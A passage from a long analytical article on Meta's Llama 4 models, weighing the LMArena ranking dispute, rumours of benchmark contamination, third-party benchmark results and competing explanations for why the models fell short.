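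LMArena's estimate counts only the gain from luck, because it assumes that all versions of a model are equally capable. The Decoder reports that the researchers called this assumption unrealistic, since versions often differ in ability. LMArena considers the gain from those differences a good thing, because a benchmark should help a company find its best model. Both positions are reasonable when the company releases the version that scored highest.

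They also disagreed about the live test. LMArena said that the scores of the identical copies were within each other's margins of error and so gave no evidence of a real difference. But Singh and colleagues were showing that chance alone could put two copies of the same model several places apart, and a company exploits this variation when it keeps the higher score. The test with different versions gives weaker evidence about quality because, judging by the margins in the paper, the 38-point gap is only about twice its standard error.

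LMArena defended its fairness by saying that its testing policy had been public since March 2024, that any provider could submit as many private models as the site had room for, and that it had helped Cohere test nine since January 2025. Singh and colleagues counted four from Cohere, all part of their experiment, but LMArena's figure includes image models and covers a longer period. LMArena also said that it had always published results only for publicly available models. That is hard to reconcile with its listing of Experimental Maverick in second place when nobody could download the model, so LMArena deserves some of the blame for the misleading ranking.

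LMArena accepted part of the criticism. It planned to mark a released model's score as "provisional" until 2,000 new votes had come in if the company had tested more than 10 versions at once. Meta's 27 versions would have exceeded that limit.

None of this shows how Meta arrived at 1417. Singh and colleagues did not have the private models' scores, so they could not check whether Experimental Maverick was the best of the 27, or by how much. Some of the others may have been versions of Scout, or tests of something unrelated to popularity. Luck probably contributed little, since an extra 20 points raises a model's chance of winning a vote from 50% to only 53%. The difference between second and 32nd place looks much more like the result of the tuning Zuckerberg described.

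Each private version also collects prompts from real users. Singh and colleagues found that one version collected 5.9% of prompts, while three collected 19.4%. These prompts are useful because users repeat some of them, and 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 appeared again word for word the next month.

To see what such data could do, they trained three copies of a Cohere model that differed only in how much of their post-training material came from the Arena. They compared each copy with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on 500 difficult Arena prompts, with GPT-4o as the judge:

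| Share of Arena data | Wins against Llama 3.1 8B | MMLU (general knowledge) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The copies got much better at Arena prompts without getting better at general knowledge. LMArena fairly objected that an AI judge scoring a fixed set of questions is not the same as people voting on the live site. There is also no direct evidence that Meta trained Experimental Maverick on prompts from its private tests. But the experiment makes it easier to understand how one version of a model could do very well on LMArena while another version from the same time came 32nd.

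### The rumour about test questions

The most serious accusation would affect all of Meta's benchmark results. According to Fast Feed's summary of a VentureBeat article, somebody claiming to work at Meta wrote on 1point3acres, a Chinese-language forum, shortly after the launch that the model had been doing badly and that managers had told staff to "blend test sets from various benchmarks" into its training to produce a presentable result. A model trained this way can memorise answers, so its score no longer indicates how it would handle a new question.

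The writer claimed to have offered to resign over the practice and to have asked Meta to leave their name off Llama 4's technical report. Neowin's *Meta pushes back on Llama 4 benchmark cheating allegations* reproduces part of the post, in which the writer also says they had heard that Meta's vice-president of AI had resigned for the same reason. The rumour spread quickly on X and Reddit. According to Neowin, it sounded believable largely because people were already reporting that the model behaved differently in different places.

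Ahmad Al-Dahle, who led Meta's generative AI group, denied the charge on X. "That's simply not true and we would never do that," he wrote, according to VentureBeat's *Meta defends Llama 4 release against 'reports of mixed quality,' blames bugs*. He attributed the uneven quality to services that had not yet set the models up properly.

His denial is some evidence against the charge, since he was in a position to know and lying would have been a large risk when former employees could contradict him. But he was also defending his own project. The anonymous post is even weaker evidence, because it included no documents and nobody has publicly confirmed who wrote it.

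A model can also learn test questions without anyone intending it. The internet text used for training often includes published benchmarks, as Heise notes, and many companies have faced similar accusations. Beebom mentions one against Meta from February 2025. Al-Dahle's statement answers the charge of deliberate cheating better than the charge of accidental contamination, because a company that never set out to train on a test can still have some of the questions in its data.

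Recent test questions are less likely than older ones to have been in a model's training data. According to Meta's page, its LiveCodeBench programming score used problems from October 2024 to February 2025, and Maverick still did much better on that test than the largest Llama 3.1 model. Memorised answers are therefore unlikely to account for all of the improvement over Llama 3, though contamination may still have affected other benchmarks.

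### LeCun's statement that results were "fudged"

In January 2026, the same month as Bosworth's interview, Yann LeCun told the Financial Times that Llama 4's results "were fudged a little bit". LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, was leaving his job as Meta's chief AI scientist after more than a decade. He said the team had got better scores by using "different models for different benchmarks". Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'* presented this as confirmation that Meta had manipulated the benchmarks.

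How much LeCun confirmed depends on what he meant by "different models". He may have meant what was already known, that Meta used Experimental Maverick for LMArena and the released version of Maverick for the other tests. Or he may have meant that Meta used specially prepared versions for several of the tests in its main table, perhaps one for programming and another for science. That would be a new and much more serious claim, because Meta presented those scores as belonging to the models people could download. The published quotations fit either reading, and LeCun doesn't name the benchmarks in them. He also doesn't mention training on test questions, so the quotations don't support the anonymous post.

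LeCun did not lead the Llama 4 team. The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* reports that he had recently said he'd had almost nothing to do with Meta's language models since the first Llama. As chief scientist he would have heard a good deal about Llama 4, but he was probably repeating what colleagues had told him. He also had little reason to protect Llama's reputation, since he was starting a company based on a different approach to AI and considers language models a "dead end" on the way to superintelligence. But "a little bit" is mild wording for someone with a grudge.

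Outsiders can check the more serious reading because the weights are public. If Meta had used a special version for its programming or science scores, the released Maverick should fall clearly short of them on the same tests under the same conditions. Meta's notes list some of those conditions. Meta gave the model no worked examples, took its most probable answer each time, did not choose answers by a vote among several attempts, and averaged repeated runs on the two tests whose results varied most.

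## Whether Llama 4 excelled at anything

Outsiders have rerun some of Meta's tests, and the released Maverick scored close to what Meta advertised. vLLM, which makes popular software for running language models on servers, got about 80% on MMLU-Pro and 89% on the chart-reading test ChartQA, both within a point of Meta's figures. Meta's engineers helped with that check, but *Llama 4 Maverick*, a results page from the research institute Epoch AI, also gives 67% on the science test GPQA Diamond, where Meta reported 69.8%. So on these three tests, at least, Meta's scores did not come from a special version much better than the one people could download. The reruns don't show whether the model had seen the questions in training, because that would raise its scores in the reruns as well as in Meta's own tests.

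Bosworth's complaint that Llama 4 "wasn't amazing at anything" could be true even if Meta earned all those scores honestly, since a model can be good at many things without being the best at any. Whether Llama 4 excelled also depends on which models it is compared with, because it is easier to be the best open-weight model than the best model overall. Most of the results below date from April 2025, and newer models have long since surpassed every model in them.

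### General ability

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, combines seven tests of reasoning, coding and mathematics into one index. The Decoder reported that in the first results for Llama 4, Maverick scored 49 and Scout 36. Maverick was ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one point behind GPT-4o, and four points behind the latest DeepSeek V3, which had come out less than two weeks earlier. DeepSeek V3 led the 16 models in that comparison, which evidently left out reasoning models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro. DeepSeek V3 also has open weights, so Maverick was second even among non-reasoning models with open weights.

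Maverick scored 54.38 on LiveBench, which regularly replaces its questions so that models can't have memorised them. That put it just behind Gemini 2.0 Flash, which Meta had claimed to beat, and DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B. Trailing the DeepSeek model is awkward for Meta, because it was made by training a Llama 3 model on the output of DeepSeek's own reasoning model.

Epoch AI's index, which covers many more benchmarks, ranked Maverick 15th of the 101 models it tracked at the time of release. That put it in the top sixth, so it was not a bad model, though it was not a leading one either. Its score is level with those of DeepSeek V3 and Qwen3-8B. Alibaba released Qwen3-8B later the same month, with about a fiftieth as many parameters as Maverick. Maverick now ranks 160th of 248.

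These averages conceal very uneven results. Vals AI's *Llama 4 Maverick and Llama 4 Scout evaluated on all benchmarks!* (2025) ranked Maverick fifth of 27 models on both GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro, but 28th of 34 on tax questions, 37th of 54 on contract law and last of 32 on MedQA, a medical test. Vals AI described this as a gap between public benchmarks and private ones, whose questions developers can't see. That gap would make sense if Llama 4 had learned public test questions, but MedQA draws on published medical-exam questions, so Maverick's worst result doesn't fit that explanation. Vals AI also ran its tests within two days of the release, when some companies were still hosting the models incorrectly.

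### Abstract puzzles

ARC-AGI is a set of visual puzzles. Each shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and in every pair the same hidden rule, such as filling each enclosed shape with yellow, turns the first grid into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that two people who tried the private puzzles of the original version, ARC-AGI-1, scored 97% and 98%.

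Maverick scored 4.38% on ARC-AGI-1 and Scout 0.5%. Both scored 0% on ARC-AGI-2, a harder version in which each puzzle was solved by at least two members of the public. These are terrible scores, but they didn't set Llama 4 apart. Epoch AI lists the same 4% and 0% for an OpenAI model that came out nine days later. The best scores on its list are now 99% and 96%.

### Programming

The Aider polyglot benchmark shows a much clearer weakness. Epoch AI's *Aider Polyglot* describes it as 225 of the hardest exercises from a programming-education site, in six languages. The model edits code files, and a program then tests the result. If any test fails, the model sees the errors and gets a second attempt. The score is the share of exercises that pass every test within two attempts.

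The comparison scores come from two posts on Willison's blog, *Aider Polyglot leaderboard results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet* (2025) and an earlier one about a French coding model.

| Model | Aider polyglot | Open weights | Reasoning model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with extended thinking | 64.9% | No | Yes |
| OpenAI o1 | 62% | No | Yes |
| DeepSeek V3 (first version) | 48% | Yes | No |
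| Llama 4 Maverick | 16% | Yes | No |
| Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B | 16% | Yes | No |

Meta could fairly say that Maverick was not competing with the top two. It could not say that as easily about DeepSeek V3, which also had open weights, also answered without lengthy reasoning, and completed three times as many exercises as Maverick.

FastML's *Llama 4 smells bad* emphasizes Maverick's tie with Qwen 2.5 Coder, an older model less than a tenth its size. The size comparison is fair for memory but not for computation, since Qwen uses all 32 billion of its parameters for every token and Maverick uses only 17 billion. Qwen was also built specifically for coding, while Maverick was meant to be a general-purpose model.

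Results were similar on BigCodeBench, which tests whether a model can write Python programs that use existing software libraries. Maverick barely beat Gemma 3, a Google model with 27 billion parameters. Maverick had looked better on LiveCodeBench, where Meta reported 43.4%, but that benchmark mostly involves writing short programs from scratch. Aider also tests whether a model can edit existing files in a prescribed format and fix its own mistakes, which is closer to what programmers wanted from an assistant in 2025.

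### Why a story is harder than a planted sentence

Part of Meta's evidence for Scout's ten-million-token window was that the model could find a piece of information hidden in a very long text. Fiction.live, a site where writers share stories, had a more demanding test. According to Epoch AI, it consists of 36 questions about 30 stories, each in several versions of different lengths. A model has to follow the order of events, infer what the writer only implies, and keep track of what each character knows.

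The Decoder reported that with 120,000 tokens of text, Gemini 2.5 Pro got 90.6% of the questions right, Maverick 28.1% and Scout 15.6%. Maverick did no better than Llama 3.3. The test has so few questions that each is worth about three points, so the difference between Maverick and Scout could be luck, but the much larger difference between either of them and Gemini could not.

Suppose somebody hides the sentence "The code for the blue safe is 4417" in a novel and asks a model for the code. The question shares several words with the sentence, and attention works by matching related tokens, so the model can answer from that one match without using the rest of the book.

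Suppose the question is whether Anna knew the letter was forged when she met the lawyer. The answer may not be in any single sentence. The model has to find the scene where somebody exposes the forgery, work out whether Anna was there, and determine whether she met the lawyer before or after that scene. A later chapter may reveal that she had known all along. The model can get the answer wrong if it misses any of this.

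Small error rates therefore add up quickly. If a model handles each necessary fact correctly 98% of the time, and its errors are independent, its chance of handling all k facts correctly is 0.98^k, which is 82% for ten facts and 36% for fifty. *NeedleChain* (2025) found a similar pattern when it tested Llama 3.3, GPT-4o and three other models. All five were nearly perfect at finding planted facts. But when a question required them to combine the facts, their accuracy began to drop above ten facts and was no longer high at fifty, although the whole text was only about 500 tokens long.

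Llama 4's design may have made this worse. According to vLLM, in three out of every four attention layers a token can draw only on tokens in the same chunk of text. The remaining layers connect distant passages but lack position information. They can match a question to a sentence anywhere in a book, but they have no direct signal of whether chapter 2 came before chapter 30. This is only a guess at the cause, and Llama 3.3 did about as badly without this design.

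### What is left of the ten-million-token claim

A later and much larger test confirms the weakness with ordinary business questions. Roig (2026), in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, generated documents from a database of invented facts, so no model could have seen them in training. Some questions concern a single document, others require counting or comparing across several, and some are traps about people or things that don't exist. The table gives the percentage of questions that each model answered correctly at its best settings.

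| Model | 32,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens | 200,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maverick | 86.5 | 63.9 | 61.6 |
| Scout | 68.3 | 49.9 | 46.1 |
| Llama 3.1 (405 billion) | 84.8 | 58.3 | Not tested |
| DeepSeek V3 | 80.0 | 68.6 | Not tested |
| Qwen3 Next (September 2025) | 93.9 | 87.9 | 82.7 |

The first column is one of Maverick's best results anywhere. Roig tested 35 open-weight models, and all ten that beat Maverick at 32,000 tokens came out after it. So Maverick was the best of the tested models available in early April 2025 on documents of moderate length, although it led Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 by less than two points. It was especially good at finding facts in a single document, with 96.7% correct. But it invented answers to 29% of the trap questions, and to 43% at 200,000 tokens.

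Llama 4 thus did badly at between 1% and 2% of Scout's advertised window. These lengths are shorter than the 256,000-token passages on which Meta trained Scout, so extending the window beyond the training length can't explain the poor results.

None of these tests used a text close to ten million tokens long, and they don't contradict Meta's narrower claim that Scout could accept a text of that length and find a detail in it. But a customer reading about a ten-million-token window would probably expect to load a company's archive and ask questions about all of it. The results make it very unlikely that Scout could do that well.

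No other model of the time could do it either. *CorpusQA* (2026) tested models on questions that require analyzing a whole collection of documents. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 80.19 at 128,000 tokens and 50.73 at a million, still far ahead of the other models tested at that length. For four and ten million tokens, the researchers used systems that search the collection or work through it in pieces, instead of giving a model the whole text. A model with a much smaller window can also be used this way.

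### Whether faulty hosting was to blame

Al-Dahle said the reports were mixed because Meta had released the models as soon as they were ready, and outside services would need several days to get them working properly. This was plausible, because the software that runs downloaded weights has to repeat Meta's calculations exactly. A small mistake can make the answers worse even if the model still writes fluent text.

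Some of the early failures were clearly faults of this kind. In *Initial impressions of Llama 4*, Willison (2025) described asking Scout to summarise a long online discussion. It produced nonsense and ended up repeating "The reason)" over and over. When he tried another host, Scout followed his instructions but wrote only 630 tokens. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote 5,584 for the same request, and Willison thought its summary "massively better".

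Engineers then found bugs, and Unsloth, which makes compressed versions of open models, lists several. Some software was applying one normalisation step across all the attention heads, the parallel units that compute attention, when each head needed its own. Fixing this raised Llama 4's score on MMLU-Pro from 68.58% to 71.53%. Another bug was a constant ten times too small. Meta also changed a setting that controls how Scout handles positions in long texts.

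The accounting-software company Digits had been surprised that Scout did worse than Llama 3.3 on the company's own benchmark. Digits' *Significant Performance Improvements in Llama-4-Scout with Latest vLLM Updates* reports that after the vLLM fixes, Scout's accuracy rose from 46.4% to 51.9%, overtaking Llama 3.3, and its time per answer fell from 4.89 seconds to 1.98. Its rate of invented answers rose slightly, from 0.46% to 0.58%.

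Artificial Analysis also raised its scores, but for a different reason. It had been marking multiple-choice answers wrong when the model wrote "The best answer is A" instead of using the expected format. Accepting that wording raised Scout's score from 36 to 43 and Maverick's from 49 to 50.

So Al-Dahle was partly right, and early testers were too harsh, particularly on Scout. But the fixes raised scores by only three to seven points, while Maverick trailed DeepSeek V3 by 32 points on Aider and Gemini by more than 60 on Fiction.live. Roig's main servers ran versions of vLLM from October 2025 or later, months after these repairs, and Maverick's score still fell 23 points between 32,000 and 128,000 tokens.

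### Price, images and open weights

Llama 4's defenders could reasonably point to its price. Maverick cost about a tenth as much as GPT-4o. According to The Decoder, it was also cheaper than DeepSeek V3, and Scout was cheaper still. For a company with millions of simple questions to answer, a model that scored within a point of GPT-4o at that price was an excellent deal.

Maverick's price has stayed more competitive than its quality. Artificial Analysis' *Llama 4 Maverick* now lists the model at $0.25 per million input tokens and $1.00 per million output tokens, about half the median for comparable open models. It also reports that Maverick starts answering in 1.14 seconds, against a median of 3.13, but then writes more slowly than average. It lists Maverick's score on the current version of the index as 9, where the median is 12.

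Maverick was also good with images. Vals AI ranked it fourth of 17 models on MMMU-Pro, a test of college-level questions about pictures and diagrams, and vLLM's rerun supports Meta's chart-reading score. DeepSeek V3, the strongest open rival, could not read images, so developers who wanted one downloadable model for both text and pictures had a reason to choose Maverick.

*Llama 4 is a technical triumph and a strategic stumble* (*Ignorance.ai*, 2025) made the most favourable overall case, praising the mixture-of-experts design, the built-in image input and the long context window. It blamed the poor reception mostly on a rushed launch. But the strengths it praised are design features, and their value depends on the results they produce. The article also pointed out that no known host offered the long window.

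Open weights were also valuable, but DeepSeek offered them too, and Llama 4 was less useful to hobbyists than its predecessors. Willison could run small Llama 3.2 models on his phone. The smallest Llama 4 model, even compressed to 4 bits per parameter, was too big for two Nvidia RTX 4090s, which are high-end consumer graphics cards. It did run well on an expensive Mac with at least 96 gigabytes of memory.

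### Tool use

Some developers argued in April 2025 that critics were judging Maverick on the wrong tasks, and that it specialised in using tools. A model uses a tool by writing a command, such as a database query, which other software runs before returning the result. This speciality would have been useful, because Zuckerberg had promised in January that Llama 4 would be able to act as an agent.

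*How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?* (Roig, 2025) gives the best evidence for this view. The benchmark it uses has 19 scenarios, most of them office chores, and each model attempts each scenario about 240 times. In one scenario, the model has to copy two particular lines out of a long file. In another, it has to answer a question from a database without being told which tables matter. The names and numbers change from trial to trial, so a model can't succeed by memorising answers.

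Maverick completed 74.6% of the trials, compared with 59.4% for DeepSeek V3. This is a large lead over an open model that had beaten Maverick on Aider and whose updated version had beaten it on general ability. The result is probably the best counterexample to Bosworth's claim, at least among open models. But the comparison uses the original DeepSeek V3 from December 2024, not the stronger update. Maverick was also inconsistent. On some tasks with missing information, it did only slightly better than Granite 4 Small, an IBM model with 32 billion parameters.

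Any lead Maverick had in tool use did not last long. DeepSeek V3.1, released in August 2025, completed 92.2% of the trials, also without using a reasoning mode.

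## Competing explanations of why Llama 4 fell short

Llama 4's results were uneven, which makes them hard to explain. Maverick came within a point of GPT-4o on Artificial Analysis' index of general ability, but completed only a third as many Aider programming exercises as DeepSeek V3. Meta never released Behemoth, which Zuckerberg had called the company's first model near the frontier. People inside and outside Meta have blamed a lack of focus, a neglected research programme, too little computing power, and bad management.

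### Lack of focus

At Davos, Bosworth complained that Llama 4 lacked a point of view. If that was the main problem, we would expect the model to have been decent at most things but the best at none, and Meta's plans to show a team pursuing many goals at once.

Meta's plans do look like that. The team was attempting its first mixture of experts, built-in image input and a ten-million-token window in the same release. Meta also pretrained the models on 200 languages, with ten times as many multilingual tokens as Llama 3. A post-mortem from the research firm SemiAnalysis describes similar trouble inside the project. According to Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Zhou (2025), in *Meta Superintelligence*, the team had competing research directions and no leader who decided between them. (This is Dylan Patel, not the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel.)

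But DeepSeek V3 was also a general-purpose model, and it was far better at programming than Maverick. A lack of focus can explain why Llama 4 had no outstanding skill, but not why Maverick did so much worse than another generalist. Zuckerberg's stated preference for a fast, cheap assistant also suggests that Meta had a priority, even if it didn't follow it closely in the rest of the project.

### A research pipeline that ran dry

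Bosworth gave a fuller account in July 2026, telling Kantrowitz that Meta had "pulled every stop we had into Llama 3, and unwittingly killed the pipeline".

Bosworth described three kinds of work that a lab has to do at the same time. Some people build the base, meaning the current main model. Others develop an incremental improvement on it. A third group does what he called "pathfinding", exploring entirely new methods that may not work. According to Bosworth, Llama 3 had "pulled forward all the future bets", so Meta had no pathfinding to draw on when it built Llama 4, while other labs still had theirs. That left Meta behind on reasoning and mixture of experts.

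The damage from this kind of mistake shows up late. Suppose a new method takes 18 months to go from a first experiment to being reliable enough for a large training run. If the explorers all work on Llama 3 until its release in April 2024 and then return to exploring, their next method will be ready in October 2025, six months after Llama 4 came out. In the meantime the company looks stronger, because Llama 3 contains ideas that would otherwise have gone into its successor. This may be why Bosworth says the problem was "unbeknownst to us at the time".

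If he is right, Llama 4 should have adopted important techniques late, and the techniques it did adopt should have been immature.

Release dates show that Meta was late. Llama 4, released in April 2025, was its first model family to use a mixture of experts, and Mistral had released an open-weight mixture-of-experts model in December 2023. OpenAI previewed its reasoning model o1 in September 2024, seven months before Meta released Scout and Maverick without a reasoning version.

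The evidence of immaturity comes mainly from Patel and colleagues, who describe several problems with Behemoth, including how it assigned tokens to experts. Meta reportedly began training Behemoth with each expert taking the tokens that scored highest for it, whereas the finished Maverick sends each token to its highest-scoring expert. If a batch has 128,000 tokens and there are 16 experts, each expert might take 8,000. This keeps all the experts equally busy, so the hardware runs efficiently, but several experts may take the same token while no expert takes others.

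Letting experts choose their tokens also causes trouble once the model is in use. A chatbot writes one token at a time, so an expert no longer has thousands of tokens to choose from. Meta therefore switched methods partway through training. Patel and colleagues say that such a switch is common with this design, but that it left Behemoth clearly worse than a model that had let tokens choose their experts throughout.

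They also blame chunked attention, which in most of Llama 4's layers lets each token draw only on tokens in its own block of text. Chunking saves computation because ordinary attention takes roughly four times the work when a text doubles in length. Splitting 16,000 tokens into two blocks of 8,000 therefore halves the work. But the blocks are a serious weakness for a reasoning model, whose reasoning may span several of them. According to Patel and colleagues, Meta lacked the tests that would have revealed the problem.

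Meta also changed its training data partway through the run, switching from public collections of web pages to text from its own web crawler. The new source was probably better in principle, but the team struggled to clean it and remove duplicates because nobody had tried the process at that scale.

Patel and colleagues name no sources for any of this and present their diagnosis as what they "believe". They suggest that Behemoth needed at least three or four times as much data as Llama 3, whereas Meta's figure is "more than double". The chunked attention is real, though, since the released models also use it, and the rest sounds like a team testing its ideas during the main training run because it had not done so beforehand.

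Patel and colleagues say that some of Llama 4's design choices went into the model without proper ablations, experiments that add or remove one feature at a time to measure its effect. Other labs try hard to avoid this. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* quotes Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, on why experiments come before an expensive run: "You want to be sure that you've algorithmically got the right thing".

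Bosworth's explanation needs a small correction. Llama 4 contained plenty of new ideas, but Meta seems to have lacked new ideas that it had already tested.

LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, disputes even that. According to The Decoder, he told the Financial Times that researchers had produced many new ideas and "really cool stuff" that the product teams should have used, but those teams chose what was safe and proven. However, LeCun regards language models as a dead end, so some of these ideas may have belonged to a different approach to AI and would have done little for Llama 4. His complaint about excessive caution is also hard to reconcile with the untested features that Patel and colleagues describe. Perhaps the team made a cautious choice when it copied a mixture of experts from its rivals, but then implemented the details carelessly.

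### Too little computing power

A third explanation is that Meta used too little compute (the total number of arithmetic operations in training). Zuckerberg seems to have believed something like this, since Patel and colleagues say he identified talent and compute as Meta's two main shortcomings.

Besides the two operations per active parameter that a model needs to process a token, learning from that token takes about four more, because the training program has to work out how each parameter contributed to the error. So the standard estimate is

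training operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Maverick has 17 billion active parameters and learned from about 22 trillion tokens. Behemoth has 288 billion, and Meta's data mixture contained a little over 30 trillion tokens. This gives

Maverick: 6 × (17 × 10^9) × (22 × 10^12) ≈ 2.2 × 10^24

Behemoth: 6 × (288 × 10^9) × (30 × 10^12) ≈ 5.2 × 10^25

Epoch AI publishes the same figure as a preliminary estimate for Behemoth, along with estimates for rival models. In the table below, the figures for DeepSeek V3 and Maverick come from the formula, and the rest come from Epoch AI.

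| Model | Training operations (× 10^24) | Precision of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Grok-3 (xAI) | 460 | High |
| GPT-4.5 | 64 | Low |
| Behemoth | 52 | High, but preliminary |
| Llama 3.1 (405 billion) | 38 | High |
| GPT-4o | 38 | Low |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 34 | Low (11 to 100) |
| DeepSeek V3 | 3.3 | From published sizes |
| Maverick | 2.2 | From published sizes |

The low-precision figures are rough. When a developer publishes too little about a model, Epoch AI often infers its compute from its benchmark scores. When Epoch AI checked this method against known cases, it was off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Epoch AI based its estimate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet on Anthropic's comments about cost. The GPT-4.5 figure may well be too low, since Epoch AI elsewhere groups that model with Grok-3 in the next generation of models. Epoch AI gives no figure for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

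Compute explains Behemoth's disappointing progress quite well. Behemoth used only about 1.4 times as much compute as the largest Llama 3.1 model, so one would expect a modest improvement. Grok-3 used nearly nine times as much as Behemoth.

It explains Maverick's weaknesses less well. DeepSeek V3 used about one and a half times Maverick's compute but completed three times as many Aider exercises. Maverick beat the largest Llama 3.1 model by 20 points on graduate-level science with about a seventeenth of its training compute. Scout, which was trained on about 40 trillion tokens, used nearly twice as much compute as Maverick but was weaker.

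These comparisons make Maverick look somewhat better than they should, because its total leaves out Behemoth's contribution as its teacher model and the formula doesn't count the benefit of having more experts to choose from. But they still show that methods mattered at least as much as compute. Grok 4 is a later example. According to Transformer, it was pretrained on more data than any earlier model, but evaluators did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5.

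Maverick's low training compute is also partly due to Meta's wish for a fast, cheap model. With only 17 billion active parameters, Maverick would have needed about 370 trillion tokens to match Llama 3.1's compute, roughly twelve times Meta's whole data mixture.

Behemoth is different, because Meta had planned a much bigger training run. On an earnings call in mid-2024, Zuckerberg said that training Llama 4 would probably take "almost 10x more" compute than Llama 3, according to Fortune (2024). That autumn he told investors that Meta was training the Llama 4 models on a cluster "bigger than 100K H100s", according to Sherwood News' *Zuckerberg*. But Meta's launch post says that Behemoth's pretraining used 32,000 GPUs, each performing 390 trillion operations a second. At that rate, the estimated run would take about 48 days. With 100,000 GPUs running at the same rate for three months, Meta could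 have performed about 3 × 10^26 operations, nearly six times Behemoth's estimated total.

So a simple shortage of chips doesn't explain Behemoth's size. Meta may have needed the other GPUs for experiments and smaller models, or had trouble making so many work together. It may also have hesitated to commit that much compute to an unproven design, which would have been sensible given the problems Patel and colleagues describe. In that case, the low compute was a result of the weak research programme, not a separate cause.

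### Pressure and management

LeCun attributed Llama 4's failure to Zuckerberg's pressure on his division to speed up AI development, according to Windows Central's *Former Chief AI Scientist calls Meta's Alexandr Wang "young and inexperienced"*, which paraphrases the Financial Times interview. The paraphrase leaves unclear whom Zuckerberg was pressuring, because LeCun had played almost no part in Meta's language models since the first Llama.

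Pressure of this kind should lead to shortcuts, skipped tests and premature releases, and much of what happened fits that pattern. Meta released the models on a Saturday, before outside services could run them properly, and apparently adopted several design choices without testing them. But engineers also skip tests when their work is poorly organised, and an outsider can't tell whether that or a lack of time was the cause here.

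LeCun is quoted more directly on what happened after the release. "Mark was really upset and basically lost confidence in everyone who was involved," he said, adding that Zuckerberg had "sidelined the entire GenAI organization", the group that built Llama 4. He also said that many people had left and that more would follow. Because these events came after the release, they can't have caused the weak results, but they may have helped end Behemoth.

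The Wall Street Journal broke the news of Behemoth's delay in May 2025, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter (Dow Jones, *Meta Is Delaying the Rollout of Its Flagship AI Model*, 2025). Meta had planned internally to release the model in April, at its first AI conference for developers. It moved the target to June and then to the autumn or later, though it had never announced a date. Engineers were struggling to improve the model significantly, and staff questioned whether it improved enough on earlier versions to justify a release. Some also worried that it wouldn't match Meta's public claims about it. Senior executives blamed the Llama 4 team. Meta declined to comment.

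The same report noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had also delayed large models, and that some researchers took this as a sign that progress was slowing everywhere. But Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 later that month and OpenAI released GPT-5 in August, so an industry-wide slowdown is a weak explanation for Behemoth's delay.

In July 2025, sources told The New York Times that Meta had finished training Behemoth but held it back because of underwhelming internal results, and that testing had stopped when the new superintelligence lab launched. BusinessGhana's *Meta built its AI reputation on openness* reproduces an article about this report, including a Meta spokesperson's reply, "We haven't released everything we've developed historically". By August, Alexandr Wang's team had abandoned Behemoth and was building a new model from scratch, according to Slashdot's *Mark Zuckerberg Plans To Shake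 Up Meta's AI Efforts, Again*, which summarises another Times report.

Llama 4's disappointing results came before the new lab existed, so the change of management can't explain them, but it might explain why nobody tried to rescue the model.

Staff departures are limited evidence for why Llama 4 fell short. The Journal reported that 11 of the 14 researchers named on the original Llama paper had left Meta, but they had worked in its fundamental research group, and a different team built the later models. Their absence could still have hurt, as two of them co-founded Mistral, which released a mixture-of-experts model well before Meta did. But Llama 3 succeeded without most of the original team, so losing them can't be a complete explanation. Loredana Crisan, Meta's vice-president of generative AI, left in August 2025, too late to have affected Scout or Maverick.

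New managers and more compute did not quickly solve the problem, either. A year after the first post-mortem, SemiAnalysis published a follow-up by Kan, Martin-Prin and colleagues (2026), *The Future of Meta Superintelligence*, which found that Muse Spark, the new lab's first public model, still trailed two open-weight Chinese models on most benchmarks. This result would be expected if the research programme takes years to rebuild, but Kan and colleagues attribute it to the disruption of replacing an entire team.

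### Whether Bosworth's two accounts fit together

Bosworth's two accounts don't contradict each other, because at Davos he described what was wrong with the finished model, and in July he described how it came about. A team busy catching up on reasoning and mixture of experts has less time to make its model outstanding at something. In the July interview he also said that Meta "weren't focused enough on it", which seems to connect the two accounts.

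But in July he meant a different kind of focus. He was saying that Meta's leaders had given AI research too little attention, treating it as "just one of many bets" until Llama 4's failure changed Zuckerberg's mind. A company can give AI a great deal of attention and still build a bland model, or choose a clear speciality and fail at it because its methods are out of date.

The two accounts also suggest different remedies. If Llama 4 mainly lacked a point of view, Meta could have improved the next model fairly quickly by choosing a few priorities. If the pipeline was empty, Meta would also have had to develop the missing methods. The July account is more informative, and the evidence of late and untested techniques supports it better. It's also a comfortable explanation for an executive, since it makes the failure a side effect of Llama 3's success.

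Neither account, as published, mentions the dispute over Llama 4's benchmark results. An empty pipeline could explain why Maverick was weak, but not why Meta chose to advertise the Arena score of a version it didn't release. Of the explanations here, only LeCun's addresses the dispute. He says Zuckerberg lost confidence in the team because of it.

### Internal evidence that would decide between them

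Meta's research records from 2023 and 2024 would be the most useful evidence, because they would show how many people worked on reasoning and mixture of experts during Llama 3's development and what happened to their results. Bosworth is right about the pipeline if hardly anyone was working on these methods, while LeCun is right if researchers had working methods that the product teams rejected.

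Results from Llama 4's small-scale trials could help separate the effect of Meta's methods from that of compute. Before a large run, a lab usually trains smaller models and uses their results to predict how the big one will do. If Llama 4's small versions were already worse than rival models trained with the same compute, the methods were at fault, and a bigger Behemoth would have wasted more money. If the small versions kept pace with those rivals, Meta probably stopped too early. Any memo explaining why Meta trained Behemoth on 32,000 GPUs would also help settle this.

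Early planning documents would show whether anyone set priorities for the model, such as speed or programming, and whether managers enforced them when the goals conflicted. The claim about pressure depends on the schedule, especially on whether engineers asked to postpone the April release and, if so, who refused.

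## What Meta claimed for its unreleased models in January 2026

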